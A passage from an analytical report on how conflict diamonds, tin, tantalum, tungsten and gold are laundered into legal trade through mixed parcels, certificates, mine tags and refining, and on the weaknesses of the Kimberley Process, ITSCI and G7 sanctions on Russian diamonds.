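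Parcel C had papers, but Beevor also describes dealers in Dubai who put stones with no certificate into mixed parcels. In the example, the dealer would then have imported 5,000 carats on paper and exported 6,000, a difference that a mass balance ought to catch. To hide it, the dealer could claim that the extra stones came from old stock, or sell 1,000 carats of the legitimate stones without recording the sale. Beevor thinks such tricks are seldom necessary, because there is "effectively no oversight" of how dealers make up mixed parcels. That claim is too sweeping for the European Union, whose law requires conclusive evidence of lawful import before re-export. The evidence about Dubai comes mainly from interviews. A former member of the UN's panel of experts on the CAR told Beevor that traders in Antwerp had recognised undeclared CAR stones in mixed parcels from Dubai. Some of these parcels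 came with forged certificates, which certain traders in Dubai sold for a time.

### Revaluation on re-export

The value on a certificate can be a sign of a false origin, because the average price per carat differs between diamond fields. In the example, the exporter declared parcel C at $50 a carat, although the stones were worth $150. This saved about $24,500 at Cameroon's export tax of 24.5 per cent, but an officer might have noticed the low price, as Swiss officials had with the Republic of Congo's exports.

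Re-export removes this clue. The dealer in Dubai sells the stones at their market value, so the new certificate matches the contents of the parcel and an officer in Antwerp finds nothing odd. The jump in value is visible only to someone who compares the import papers with the export papers, and mixing makes it harder to spot even then. On its own, parcel C would have tripled in value in Dubai. When it is mixed with parcels A and B, the total rises from $900,000 on import to $1 million on export. An official could easily attribute that 11 per cent rise to the dealer's margin and the value that sorting adds.

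Dealers have other reasons to misstate prices, which makes a suspicious price harder to interpret. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, studied the diamond trade with the Egmont Group, a network of national financial intelligence units. Their report, *Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing Through Trade in Diamonds* (2013), found the trade particularly vulnerable to over- and undervaluation. A company can sell cheaply to its own branch in a trading centre to move profits out of a producing country, or overpay for poor stones to send money abroad. *False Consumer Confidence in Diamonds*, by IMPACT (formerly Partnership Africa Canada), says that such pricing lets trading centres buy illicit diamonds for a fraction of their value.

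Declared values can also be far too high. When Global Witness (2005) asked about Lebanon's diamond imports from the Republic of Congo, a Lebanese official confirmed the source but said that the stones were artificially overvalued. The importers had declared all of them as industrial diamonds, the cheap kind used in tools, and the imports for March 2005 came to exactly $66 million. Global Witness gave no motive for the overvaluation, but an inflated value can let a dealer replace cheap stones with better ones of the same weight without changing any figure on the papers.

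### What the importing country accepts

An importing country can stop a suspicious parcel, but its officials do not always think they have the right to. In 2004, the Swiss authorities told Balint-Kurti that they could not refuse the Republic of Congo's diamonds if the certificates were correct. In effect, they relied on the issuer to make sure that what a certificate said was true.

Belgium acted differently in the case of Badica, one of the CAR's best-connected diamond buying houses, and Kardiam, its sister company in Antwerp. According to Beevor, Belgian authorities seized rough diamonds in Antwerp whose KP certificate gave the DRC as their origin and showed they had come through Dubai. Investigators believed that associates of Badica had bought the stones in areas held by Séléka, the rebel coalition, and smuggled them out through the DRC and Dubai. They linked the stones to Bria and Sam-Ouandja,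 in the eastern CAR, where armed groups controlled the mines.

The stones arrived in Antwerp with a claimed origin in the DRC, which was much more plausible than Cameroon would have been because the DRC is a large producer. They had also passed through Dubai, which put a second country between the importer and any Congolese official who might have answered questions about the parcel. The Belgian authorities needed evidence about who had bought the stones and where before they could doubt the certificate. The UN's panel of experts was investigating the same trade.

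The KP could not punish either company, because it can suspend only countries, and the CAR was already suspended. The UN Security Council sanctioned both firms in August 2015 for buying diamonds that would have financed armed groups. Former members of the panel told Beevor that other companies had also bought minerals from armed groups, but that the proof was strong enough only in this case. Badica continued to consider its listing unfair. The UN removed it from the list in 2021, after the company agreed to more training in checking its suppliers. Other traders could learn from the case that buying from rebels was risky, but how risky depended on whether investigators could prove a parcel's origin.

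### Polishing and the System of Warranties

Polishing makes such proof still harder. Beevor reports that smugglers most often send stones to India to be polished. The country cuts and polishes more than 90 per cent of the world's diamonds, and it imported about 106 million carats of rough in 2025, according to IANS's *Kimberley Process plenary on global diamond trade kicks off in Delhi* (2026). The estimated 140,000 carats of smuggled CAR stones would be about 0.13 per cent of those imports. India belongs to the KP, so a smuggler must still get the stones past Indian customs or find false papers for them. Once the stones are polished, the owner can export them as ordinary polished goods.

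For polished stones, the industry relies on the World Diamond Council's System of Warranties, which dates from the start of the KP in 2003. Each seller of rough or polished diamonds states on the invoice that the stones are conflict-free, based on personal knowledge or the previous seller's written guarantee. A polished diamond can therefore reach a jeweller with such a statement from every earlier seller.

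The warranties have the same weakness as the Cameroonian purchase receipts, since every later seller can repeat a false first promise in good faith. IMPACT describes the system as voluntary self-regulation and tells shoppers that they have no guarantee of a stone's origin. Obale wrote of its "hollowness", arguing that CAR diamonds entered the legal market so easily that it showed how little companies checked. Obale wanted more outside oversight and wanted the industry to adopt due diligence rules from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), under which companies investigate their own suppliers. The warranties give an honest buyer a written statement to hold a supplier to, but they don't show whether the supplier's own supplier was honest.

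### The G7 restrictions on Russian diamonds

Neither the KP nor the warranties could keep Russian diamonds out of Western shops after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, because Russia is a KP participant and its diamonds fund a government rather than rebels. The leaders of the Group of Seven (G7) agreed on separate restrictions in December 2023. The European Commission's *Restrictions on Diamonds* (2025) puts Russia's income from diamonds at about €4 billion a year.

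A ban on direct imports alone would have missed most of the trade, because under ordinary customs rules cutting a diamond gives it a new origin. A Russian stone polished in India becomes an Indian product. Under the new rules, a diamond's origin is the country where it was mined. The EU banned direct imports from Russia on 1 January 2024. On 1 March it extended the ban to Russian stones of at least one carat processed in third countries, and on 1 September it lowered the threshold to half a carat.

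The EU kept the KP's papers for rough diamonds but made them more demanding. Since March 2025, a certificate for a mixed parcel with stones above the limit must list every country where they were mined. Such stones must also pass through the Diamond Office in Antwerp, where officials physically inspect them and register them under a 35-digit number, called a G7 certificate. Stones that the owner held before the ban can qualify for an exemption. In the invented example, the certificate for the shipment to Antwerp would now have to list Angola, Sierra Leone and Cameroon. An officer could at least ask about the Cameroonian stones, but the list would still be wrong.

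Polished diamonds were the harder problem, and the EU twice postponed making traceability evidence mandatory. Rapaport's *EU Delays Traceability Rules, Requires Specific Mining Origin on Certs* reported that the Council of the European Union cited "governance issues" that required more work with the G7 and other countries when it moved the date to January 2026. In December 2025 the Commission acknowledged that countries still disagreed on what evidence to require, and it settled for a signed declaration, the Due Diligence Statement on Diamond Origin. Jeffay (2025), in *Stricter Rules to Outlaw Russian Diamonds*, called this an interim step towards a digital tracing system for which the EU had not set a date.

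Importers have had to supply the statement since 1 January 2026. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/506* (2026) amended the sanctions on 23 April. The traceability duty has covered stones polished in third countries since 24 April, according to the law firm Roschier's *EU adopts 20th Russia sanctions package*. The law firm Steptoe's *EU Council adopts 20th sanctions package against Russia* gives the due diligence statement as an example of acceptable evidence.

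*EU Import Guidelines* (2025), which the Antwerp World Diamond Centre (AWDC) wrote for the city's traders, says importers must declare that their stones are not Russian and be able to support this if officials ask. Suitable evidence includes G7 certificates, KP certificates for the original rough stones, invoices, transport papers and laboratory grading reports. Digital tracing is optional. The duty is "best effort", so an importer who has made reasonable checks can comply even if a stone turns out to be Russian.

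A KP certificate is weak evidence of a polished stone's origin. Suppose a cutter in India, which has not joined the ban on Russian diamonds, buys a parcel of Angolan rough and a parcel of Russian rough. The cutter can show the Angolan certificate to buyers in Europe and sell them stones from either parcel. To notice the substitution, someone would have to compare everything the cutter bought with everything the cutter sold, allowing for the weight lost in cutting. The guidelines ask importers to take steps to keep traceable stones apart from others, but the mixing may happen in a workshop the importer has never visited.

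Some Russian stones can still enter lawfully. The EU's half-carat limit applies to a stone's weight on arrival, so the ban does not cover a 0.8-carat Russian rough diamond that an Indian cutter has reduced to 0.4 carats. In December 2025 the Commission still had no date for a planned ban on jewellery made in third countries with larger Russian stones. Some old stock is also exempt. In the United States, *General License No. 104B* (2026), issued by OFAC, the Treasury office that administers sanctions, admits stones that were outside Russia before the 2024 cut-off dates and have not been exported from Russia since. In August 2026 OFAC extended this permission until 1 September 2027. IDEX Online's *US Extends Russian Diamond Import Waiver to 2027* presents the extension as a practical measure that leaves the wider restrictions in place. However, a dishonest seller can now use a false export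 date, as well as a false country of origin, to get a banned stone admitted.

The EU has also sanctioned exporters directly, as the UN did with Badica. In July 2026 it imposed sanctions on the First Diamond Company, a Russian exporter that former employees of the mining company Alrosa founded in May 2022, according to Vesti.ru's *Первая алмазная компания и ряд золотодобытчиков РФ оказались под санкциями ЕС*.

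Russia's finance ministry considers the origin checks a failure. Kommersant's *Минфин ожидает подорожания бриллиантов в странах G7* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 deputy finance minister Alexei Moiseev said he could not imagine how anyone could check every diamond, and predicted that the restrictions would raise diamond prices in G7 countries. RBC's *Минфин заявил о провале инициативы G7 по сертификации алмазов* (2026) gives the ministry's view that the G7 had not set up a separate check and could not, because Russia's share of the market is too large. The ministry has an obvious interest in saying this, and it is wrong about rough diamonds, which officials in Antwerp do inspect and register. Moiseev has a better case on polished stones, since the EU asks importers only for a reasonable effort.

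## How tags on tin, tantalum and tungsten ore were misused

Records for tin, tantalum and tungsten ore from central Africa start at the mine, with a numbered tag on every sack, whereas a diamond's certificate starts at the exporter's office, long after the stone has left the mine. The ores are cassiterite, coltan and wolframite, known as the 3Ts. Thousands of people dig them by hand in Rwanda and in the eastern DRC, where armed groups have taxed or controlled many of the mines. Tagging is meant to keep these groups' ore separate from the rest before traders can mix them.

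### From the mine to the smelter

The main tagging scheme is the International Tin Supply Chain Initiative (ITSCI), which a tin industry association and a tantalum one launched in 2009. Inspectors first check that no militia or rogue army unit controls a mine and that no children work there. If the mine passes, government staff seal and label its ore, as Mongabay's *Scheme to stop conflict minerals fails to end child labor in DRC* (2022) explains. An agent at the mine closes each sack with a numbered tag and enters the number and weight in a logbook. Another agent logs the sack at the trader's depot. Traders may clean the ore and combine sacks, so the depot's records have to link any new tags to the old ones. The exporter checks the tags in a shipment against these records, and the smelter compares the list of tags with what arrives.

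The tags improve on KP certificates, which need not name a mine. Each tag number traces to one mine and one period, so an analyst can total the ore that supposedly left that mine and check whether its diggers could have produced that much. ITSCI can also stop supplying tags to a single district or company, whereas the KP can suspend only countries.

The tag is attached to the sack and leaves no mark on the ore. The scheme relies on the agent at the mine, much as the diamond trade relies on the first buyer who fills in a sales slip. If the agent is careless, takes a bribe or fears the armed men nearby, ore from anywhere can receive a valid tag, and later checks will only confirm that the tag is valid.

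### Why buyers wanted tagged ore

Tags became valuable because of laws in the countries that buy the metal. Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, which the US Congress passed in 2010, requires companies that report to the American stock market regulator to find out whether the tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold in their products comes from the DRC or its neighbours, and to publish a yearly account of their checks. Since January 2021, an EU regulation has required importers of the same metals and their ores, above certain quantities, to investigate suppliers in conflict areas. Neither law bans the ore, but companies that buy it need evidence for their checks, and a tag from an approved mine is a convenient form of evidence.

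Global Witness complained that smelters and their customers relied on ITSCI's information instead of investigating their own suppliers. Apple's reports show how much reassurance a company could draw from such systems. Bin Sulayem's *From Avoidance to Accountability* says that for a decade Apple reported that every smelter it had identified took part in independent audits. In June 2024 Apple told its suppliers to stop buying tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold from the DRC and Rwanda, because the conflict kept auditors and certification schemes from working properly. Later that year the DRC filed criminal complaints against Apple's French and Belgian subsidiaries, alleging that smuggled minerals had entered the company's supply chain.

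The International Conference on the Great Lakes Region (ICGLR), a body of 12 states, runs a Regional Certification Mechanism for the 3Ts and gold. Inspectors classify each mine as green (certified), yellow (provisionally compliant) or red (non-compliant). A shipment with a documented chain of custody from compliant mines to the border can then receive an ICGLR certificate. In principle, this combines the KP's government signature with the mine-level records that the KP lacks. But customs officers in America, Europe and Asia have no duty to turn away coltan without an ICGLR certificate, whereas they must turn away rough diamonds without a KP certificate. Bin Sulayem considers this the main reason for the ICGLR certificate's patchy use.

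### More tags than the mines could fill

Suppose, with hypothetical figures, that an approved mine can produce four tonnes of ore a month, but its agent receives enough tags for ten. The agent can sell the spare tags to an unapproved mine or to a trader with untagged ore, who will buy them because tagged ore has more buyers. The logbook then records ten tonnes from the approved mine, and the depot and smelter each receive ten, so a mass balance along the whole chain shows no discrepancy. Someone has to visit the mine and estimate how much it can produce to discover that six tonnes came from elsewhere.

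Global Witness published its report *The ITSCI laundromat* in April 2022. According to Mongabay, its researchers spent six months of 2021 in the Congolese provinces of North and South Kivu and interviewed more than 90 people from government, business, universities and civil society. They also studied video filmed by Congolese researchers and compared their findings with earlier investigations by the UN and other groups.

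A clear case was Nzibira, a town in South Kivu that supplied about a tenth of the province's ITSCI exports. Agents there tagged 83 tonnes for export in early 2021, but the approved mines had produced less than 20 per cent of that amount, so at least 66 tonnes must have come from elsewhere. Miners, officials and traders said most of the tagged ore came from unapproved mines in the wider area, including sites that militias occupied and at least one where children regularly worked.

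Global Trade Review's *Conflict minerals due diligence scheme failing in Africa, group warns* reports that Global Witness put the illicit share of ore at Nzibira as high as 90 per cent and found similar problems at ten other locations. Global Witness' *ITSCI is Unwilling to Address Failures of its Due Diligence Scheme* (2022) gives shares of about 90 and 80 per cent for two major mining areas in South Kivu. These percentages depend on estimates of what the approved mines produced, and hand-dug mines seldom have reliable production records. But in 2016 Max Impact, a Congolese organisation that audited the Nzibira area for ITSCI, also found that the approved mines could not be producing the volumes attributed to them, and that officials and ITSCI were ignoring the ore from elsewhere.

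ITSCI called the 2022 report inaccurate and unbalanced. In Mining Weekly's *ITSCI says Global Witness report lacks balance, evidence*, it denied tolerating laundering and said it had recorded 1,300 incidents in 2021 involving the risks the report accused it of ignoring. It added that no system can prevent all fraud, and that the international guidelines it follows expect such problems in conflict areas. This is a fair defence against the charge that nobody was watching, but it does not explain how someone at Nzibira could tag at least 66 tonnes of ore that the approved mines had not produced.

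### Coltan from Rubaya

A smuggler can also take the ore to a country where tags are easier to get. Rubaya, in the Masisi territory of North Kivu, produces about 15 per cent of the world's tantalum, a metal used in the capacitors of phones, computers and cars. In April 2024 its mines were captured by the M23, an armed group that UN investigators say Rwanda's army supports and fights alongside. Rwanda denies supporting it. ITSCI suspended tagging in Masisi in December 2023 and again in May 2024, so Rubaya's tantalum ore, coltan, could no longer enter legal trade.

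The diggers kept working, and the M23 taxed them. UN experts estimated in December 2024 that the group was earning at least $800,000 a month from 120 tonnes of coltan, or about $6.70 a kilogram, Swissinfo reports. Boss Mining Solutions, a Rwandan exporter that the UN experts later accused of buying smuggled ore, sold coltan abroad for about $44 a kilogram in 2024, so the levy was roughly 15 per cent of the export price.

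The UN Group of Experts on the DRC, a panel that reports to the Security Council, concluded that the rebels had fraudulently exported at least 150 tonnes of coltan to Rwanda in 2024, where it was mixed with Rwandan production. According to Reuters' *Congo rebels muddy minerals market with illegal Rwanda exports, says UN report* (2025), this was the largest contamination of the region's mineral supply chain on record.

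The traffic grew after the M23 captured Goma and Bukavu, the capitals of North and South Kivu, in early 2025. The UN Group of Experts on the DRC's *Final report of the Group of Experts* (2025) describes trucks crossing the border at Goma, usually at night. In the last week of March, nine trucks and three other vehicles carried an estimated 195 tonnes into Rwanda, more than the panel's minimum estimate for all of 2024. Nobody weighed the ore, and the experts assumed loads of 20 tonnes per truck and 5 per other vehicle. The total exceeds six weeks of Rubaya's estimated output, so the vehicles probably carried accumulated stock, or some of the trucks were not full.

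The M23 also raided exporters' warehouses and took more than 500 tonnes of 3T ore, some of it already tagged. Video showed its men pulling the tags off. ITSCI immediately cancelled all the tags and logbook entries for the looted ore, which made it ineligible for trade. Diamonds, which have one certificate for a whole parcel, lack this safeguard. But cancelling a tag only stops people from using its number again. Once the tags were removed, nothing on the sacks identified the ore, and the looters could send it to Rwanda to mix with local production. The M23 moved a further 186 tonnes of looted ore, which had never been tagged, across Lake Kivu from the trading town of Nyabibwe.

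The UN experts found that Boss Mining, a member of ITSCI, had bought part of the smuggled ore. A 2012 UN report had already named the company's representative, Eddy Habimana, for smuggling minerals out of the DRC. Miningmx's *UN names Rwandan firm in Congo mineral trafficking* reports that the firm exported at least 150 tonnes of coltan in 2024, worth $6.6 million. Habimana replied that everything the company bought complied with international guidelines. Rwandan exporters in ITSCI need tags that match their shipments, so if the company's paperwork did comply, the smuggled ore must have received tags meant for Rwandan mines.

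Global Witness' estimates are higher than the UN's. Its report *Who buys Rwanda's smuggled coltan?* (2026) traces more than 2,000 tonnes. bne IntelliNews' *Conflict coltan from DRC entering global supply chains via Rwanda* (2026) cites Global Witness' estimate that at least 1,400 tonnes crossed the border in the first year after the M23 took Rubaya. Rubaya's output of 120 tonnes a month adds up to almost exactly that over a year, so the estimate is plausible if nearly all of it went to Rwanda. Global Witness concluded from customs records and a year of other research that at least five of the seven companies behind 85 per cent of Rwanda's coltan exports had bought ore from the DRC's conflict areas. Traders sold it on to smelters in China and Kazakhstan. The metal may have reached the suppliers of Apple, Nvidia and Toyota, among others, though Global Witness did not accuse these companies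 of knowing its source.

By late 2025 the M23 also held Nzibira, the town where Global Witness had found the surplus tags. The UN Group of Experts on the DRC calculated that the M23 controlled nearly half of South Kivu's tin and tantalum ore and over two-thirds of its tungsten ore (*Midterm report of the Group of Experts*, 2025).

### What Rwanda's figures can hide

Rwanda has its own mines, so its exporters can plausibly claim a domestic source, as Ghana's diamond exporters could, but only for as much ore as those mines can produce. The Rwanda Development Board, a government agency, said the country produced 8,000 to 9,000 tonnes of the three ores a year. The UN experts found that the national statistics institute, independent geological studies and ITSCI's records all contradicted this figure. Exporters who argued that their volumes were plausible had not obtained the independent geological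 checks that industry standards require.

Rwanda's exports exceeded even the board's production estimate, the country's highest. Official exports were just under 10,000 tonnes in 2024 and 13,295 tonnes in 2025. Some of the 2025 total is tin metal, which weighs less than the ore used to make it, so the total understates the amount of ore involved. Old stocks and lawful imports could explain part of the difference, but Rwanda ought to be able to show where the rest came from.

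In Mining Weekly's *Mineral smuggling from Congo to Rwanda at unprecedented levels, UN says* (2025), Rwanda's government spokesperson, Yolande Makolo, answered the UN's findings by contrasting the eastern DRC with Rwanda, which she said had a "regulated and formalized mining sector" and investment in processing. The New Times' *How Rwanda's 3Ts exports grew by 46.2%* reports that people in the industry credited the growth in 2025 to higher world prices, new investment and more modern mining. The 46.2 per cent is probably a rise in value, since official tonnage rose by 33 per cent. Higher prices explain part of the increase in value and may have drawn more people into mining, but an independent geologist would have to check whether the mines could yield a third more in a single year.

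Rwanda has not welcomed outside investigators. In May 2025 the ICGLR's mining ministers backed a commission of inquiry after the Congolese government reported mineral smuggling from the DRC to them. Rwanda objected in a letter to the Security Council and again at a ministers' meeting in July. The ministers stood by their decision, and the ICGLR set up the commission on 3 August. Its mandate covers smuggling of gold and the 3Ts since 2022, and it may propose measures against exporters or member states.

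ITSCI had its own explanation for the rise in exports, which was that the extra ore had not passed through its system. After the UN experts published their next report in June 2026, ITSCI compared the exports it had recorded in Rwanda with the central bank's figures:

| Ore | Change in ITSCI's exports, 2024 to 2025 (tonnes) | Change in official exports, 2024 to 2025 (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Tin | −228 | +2,841 |
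| Tantalum | −316 | +212 |
| Tungsten | −273 | +268 |
| All three | −817 | +3,308 |

ITSCI recorded 6,646 tonnes in 2025, half of the official total. It acknowledged that fraud across the border had probably increased, but argued that the growth in exports must have come from companies using other tracing systems or none. This is convincing for tin, which accounts for most of the increase, because Rwanda has a tin smelter outside ITSCI whose output rose by 74 per cent between 2023 and 2025.

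The argument is much weaker for coltan. ITSCI's percentages imply that it recorded about 2,400 tonnes of tantalum ore in 2024, nearly all of Rwanda's official exports, and about four-fifths of those exports in 2025. Importing countries reported larger quantities from Rwanda, but even by their figures ITSCI's share was around four-fifths in 2024 and just under two-thirds in 2025. Much of the coltan leaving Rwanda in 2024, the year the M23 took Rubaya, therefore had ITSCI's tags. A steady total also proves little, because smuggled ore can replace Rwandan ore without increasing the total.

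ITSCI itself opened 51 inquiries in Rwanda into implausible volumes or false origins between October 2024 and March 2025. By mid-2026 it had suspended six exporters, including some that the UN experts had named, for failing to show that they had checked their suppliers. It had also stopped supplying tags to several mining companies that used more than one tracing service. Such a company could put its own ore through one system and use the other system's tags for ore from elsewhere, and neither operator would see the whole quantity. Global Witness reported that the rival schemes had also failed to notice the risks with some exporters.

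### Gold after melting

A laboratory may be able to tell something about where coltan was mined, even if it was looted. Gold can lose that link to its source within days of leaving the mine. If a refiner melts 60 kilograms of gold from a licensed mine with 40 kilograms from a militia's pit, every resulting bar is two-fifths militia gold. Rebels' diamonds remain separate stones when they are mixed into a parcel, but the militia's gold can't be picked out of the refined bars. Refining also removes most of the impurities that might have hinted at a source, and the bar carries the refiner's stamp.

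The refiner's purchase records are then the only evidence of origin. The refiner can launder smuggled gold by attributing it to a licensed mine that produces less than it claims, or by recording it as scrap jewellery, which leaves no mine to inspect. A mass balance will not expose this, because the smuggled gold is included in the recorded purchases.

Gold is also far easier to carry. At late-2025 prices a kilogram was worth more than $100,000, as much as two tonnes of coltan at the price Boss Mining received. The M23 needed trucks to move Rubaya's ore across the border, but a courier can carry the same value of gold in a bag. The UN Group of Experts on the DRC reported in 2025 that armed groups controlled gold mines in Ituri, a province north of the Kivus, and that smugglers took the gold out mainly through Kampala, the Ugandan capital. In September 2026 Amnesty International accused the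 M23 of trafficking both gold and coltan to Rwanda, and said the plunder might amount to the war crime of pillage (statement in allAfrica's *Congo-Kinshasa*, 2026).

Because so much gold passes through a few refineries, a government can put pressure on the trade there without proving where any particular bar came from. The United States sanctioned Rwanda's main gold refinery in June 2026, according to Africa Confidential's *From UN pulpit, Tshisekedi calls for crackdown on conflict minerals trade* (2026). Smelting hides the origin of tin and tantalum just as refining hides the origin of gold, but most of the region's coltan is exported as ore and smelted on another continent. Rwanda, however, has a growing tin smelter, and Congolese cassiterite smelted there could leave the country as Rwandan metal.

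### The proposal to certify ore like diamonds

Ahmed bin Sulayem, a former KP chair and long-time head of Dubai's commodities free zone, argues that company audits have failed and that governments should take over. Under his proposal, the United States, the European Union, China, Japan and South Korea would require the ICGLR certificate for the region's minerals, and customs officers would refuse ore without one. The scheme would also cover cobalt and other minerals. It would replace the KP's narrow definition of conflict with international guidelines that include forced labour, child labour and abuses by state forces. Industry and civil society would have a formal role in oversight.

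Bin Sulayem's main evidence is that conflict diamonds fell to less than 1 per cent of world trade under the KP. But the wars in Angola and Sierra Leone ended in 2002, before the first KP certificate, so the scheme explains at most part of that fall.

Coltan is a bulk commodity, and nobody can reliably trace it by its chemistry to a single mine. Bin Sulayem replies to this objection that the KP does not trace individual stones either. He argues that its strength is an audited trail of documents, and that a 50-tonne shipment of ore could have the same kind of trail back to approved mines. Ore can have such a trail and still come from somewhere else, as at Nzibira, where tags and logbooks led back to approved mines that could not have produced the ore.

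The research group IPIS, writing with the KP's civil society coalition and two other organisations, objects that the KP puts the burden of proof on states and asks too little of companies. A government that has issued a certificate has an interest in defending it and playing down the weaknesses behind it. The KP does not require private traders to undergo independent audits or publish the results, so there is little outside information to check an official's signature against. A yes-or-no certificate also gives a buyer no reason to stay and help a troubled mine improve. IPIS would keep the duty on companies to investigate their suppliers, though it concedes that progress under this approach has been "uneven and at times disappointing". It would write the duty into law and add deeper independent audits and public reporting.

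Bin Sulayem's proposal for a compulsory certificate would bring all of Rwanda's 3T exports under one set of rules, which ITSCI cannot do. Half of those exports bypassed ITSCI's system in 2025. But the certificates could still be false, because the Rwandan government would issue them for coltan that has crossed the border from Rubaya. UN experts accuse that government of supporting the M23 and reject its own agency's production figures. The other members could threaten to suspend Rwanda, but they would first need evidence against it, and Rwanda opposed the inquiry meant to collect that evidence.

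The DRC has continued to press for binding rules. President Félix Tshisekedi used the country's presidency of the Security Council in July 2026 to call for an international legal framework against minerals smuggled from the east. A few days earlier, the Council had renewed its sanctions in *Resolution 2825 (2026)*. The preamble stresses the importance of traceable mineral exports but does not oblige any country to refuse uncertified ore.

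## Why weak controls attract smuggled goods and why the scheme tolerates them

Smugglers took Rubaya's coltan to Rwanda because they could get it tagged there. A diamond smuggler can often choose among several countries by comparing what a parcel will bring after tax, the risk of seizure and the cost of the journey. This choice helps to explain which countries certify foreign stones, and why strict controls in one country mostly move the traffic to another.

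### The smuggler's choice of exit

Suppose a parcel is worth v once it has genuine export papers. In a given exit country, the smuggler runs a chance q that officials seize the parcel, and pays an export tax t if they do not. Getting there costs c. The expected net return is:

net return = (1 − q)(1 − t)v − c

The table applies this to a parcel worth $100. All figures except the two basic tax rates are illustrative. In 2016 Obale recommended that Cameroon cut its export tax from 24.5 per cent to 3 per cent, in line with the CAR's other neighbours.

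| Exit | Tax (t) | Chance of seizure (q) | Cost (c) | Net return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cameroon | 24.5% | 2% | $1 | $73 |
| A neighbour with a low tax | 3% | 10% | $4 | $83 |
| Cameroon, declaring a third of the value | 8.2% (effective) | 2% | $1 | $89 |
| Cameroon after a tax cut | 3% | 2% | $1 | $94 |

In the first two rows, Cameroon is closer and its officials seldom seize anything, but its tax takes almost a quarter of the value. The smuggler earns about $10 more by taking the parcel to the neighbouring country, which remains the better choice until officials there seize about 21 per cent of parcels. Cameroon could raise its own seizure rate from 2 to 50 per cent without reducing this smuggler's earnings, because the parcel would go next door anyway.

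A closed trading club is therefore about as strict as its easiest exit. This is approximate because an exit becomes riskier as more smugglers use it. The Republic of Congo was an easy exit until its exports reached a hundred times its output. The best exit for a large quantity is a country with lax officials and mines so big that a few thousand extra carats attract no attention. This fits Obale's suspicion that some CAR stones received their papers in the DRC. Smugglers also need buyers they can trust, so they may keep to a familiar route even when another would pay better.

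An exporter who dishonestly declares only a third of the parcel's value pays an effective tax of 8.2 per cent in Cameroon. That makes Cameroon the better place to export from again, as long as the low price does not alert anyone.

Obale's proposed tax cut would probably bring into Cameroon's records many stones that now cross the country undeclared, and the government would earn something from them. But as the last row shows, unless controls also improved, the cut would make Cameroon the best place to obtain genuine papers for CAR diamonds. Obale did pair the cut with stricter controls, including geological surveys, regular visits to the mines and three months in which outside experts would oversee all exports.

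### What a certifying state stands to gain

Governments set diamond taxes with smuggling in mind. In *Diamond Smuggling and Taxation in Sub-Saharan Africa*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, Vocke and Oomes (2003) attribute the large differences in diamond taxes and revenues between African countries mainly to differences in the incentive to smuggle. In their model, a government can set higher taxes where companies mine a larger share of the diamonds and where more buyers compete for them. The first result makes sense because officials can count a company mine's output at its gate. The second probably holds because diggers who can sell to only one or two buyers already get a poor price at home, so even a small tax may be enough to lead them to smuggle the stones abroad.

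Lax inspection attracts smuggled stones just as a low tax does. In the example, if the neighbour cut its tax by one percentage point, the smuggler's return would rise by 90 cents, but the neighbour would lose a third of its tax on every parcel. If its officials instead inspected less often and the chance of seizure fell by one percentage point, the return would rise by 97 cents. This would require no change in the law and no announcement.

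Seizures can bring in money too, as when Guyana kept a third of the Battle Green parcel, but only while smugglers keep coming. Once the neighbour seizes more than about 21 per cent of parcels, smugglers go elsewhere, and the state loses the tax, the exporters' fees and the dealers' business. The people who suffer from the rebels' income live in another country, and a government that cared only about revenue would seize a parcel now and then and otherwise leave the trade alone.

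### Review visits, consensus and suspension

The KP's founders relied on pressure from other members to correct these incentives. But a review team needs the host's consent, and its findings go to a meeting where participants have to agree on what to do. Industry and civil society attend as observers and cannot vote. Beevor explains that each participant has one vote, but that the KP's rules emphasise consensus for any resolution. A civil society expert who had served on the KP's monitoring team for the CAR told Beevor that the consensus rule "biases towards the status quo".

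That bias can be strong. If each of the 60 participants had a 2 per cent chance of objecting to a proposal, and decided independently, all of them would agree only about 30 per cent of the time. In practice, governments object in blocs, which makes uncontroversial proposals more likely to pass but leaves almost no chance of acting against a country with powerful allies.

In *Indispensable integrity*, bin Sulayem defends consensus, calling its slow pace "the price of a sovereign buy-in" and arguing that states would not bind themselves to a body that could overrule them. The argument is serious because the ban on trade with outsiders works only if nearly every trading country belongs. The consensus rule can also preserve restrictions. Beevor notes that it helped block a proposal to let more districts of the CAR export.

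When members do agree that a country has broken the rules, they have few penalties to choose from. IPIS's *Kimberley Process lifts conflict diamonds embargo on the Central African Republic* calls embargoes "the only tool in its limited toolbox". This slightly exaggerates, since in 2006 the members required outside inspection of Ghana's exports instead of suspending the country. But the KP has no budget of its own to help a country repair its controls.

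Suspending a country harms honest miners as well as smugglers, which gives members a good reason to hesitate. They may also hesitate out of self-interest, since a government that supports a suspension could be the subject of the next review. Venezuela was never suspended, although its diamonds went to Guyana without papers for years. According to Beevor, it withdrew voluntarily in 2008 over the controversy.

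### Zimbabwe's Marange fields

The members' reluctance became a public scandal over Marange, a diamond field in Zimbabwe. In November 2008, after a police operation against illegal mining had led to violence, the army took the field by force. Human Rights Watch counted at least 107 deaths, and other sources more than 200. Soldiers beat and tortured people, and the army later forced people, including children, to dig for diamonds. These diamonds left the country with valid KP certificates.

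The certificates correctly gave the origin of these stones as Zimbabwe, so nobody had to launder it. The violence came from the government's own army, but the KP's definition of conflict diamonds covers only stones used by rebels and their allies. Human Rights Watch called for Zimbabwe's suspension, but acknowledged that concern for human rights was only implicit in the KP's rules.

In late 2009 Zimbabwe avoided suspension by agreeing to a reform programme, the Joint Work Plan, but the army kept control of the field. In November 2011 the KP accepted a new agreement that let Zimbabwe keep exporting certified diamonds. Global Witness said the agreement also removed the official status of the local civil society observers at Marange, the people best placed to report whether anything had changed. Global Witness, whose investigations had helped create the KP, left it in protest that December.

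Members could have refused certificates for Marange's diamonds until the army withdrew. Instead, they accepted Zimbabwe's promises, and when Zimbabwe did not keep them, members accepted a weaker agreement. The episode did Zimbabwe little lasting harm within the scheme, which it chaired in 2023, as IPIS noted at the time.

### What the embargo did to the Central African Republic

The KP did suspend the CAR after Séléka seized power in 2013. The country's official exports fell from 365,917 carats in 2012, by Beevor's figure, to 10,653 in 2016, when parts of the west could legally export again. By 2022 they had recovered to 118,044 carats, about a third of the 2012 level. Obale gives the 2012 figure as production rather than exports. Either Beevor or Obale has mislabelled it, or the CAR's officials, like Ghana's, did not count production and exports separately.

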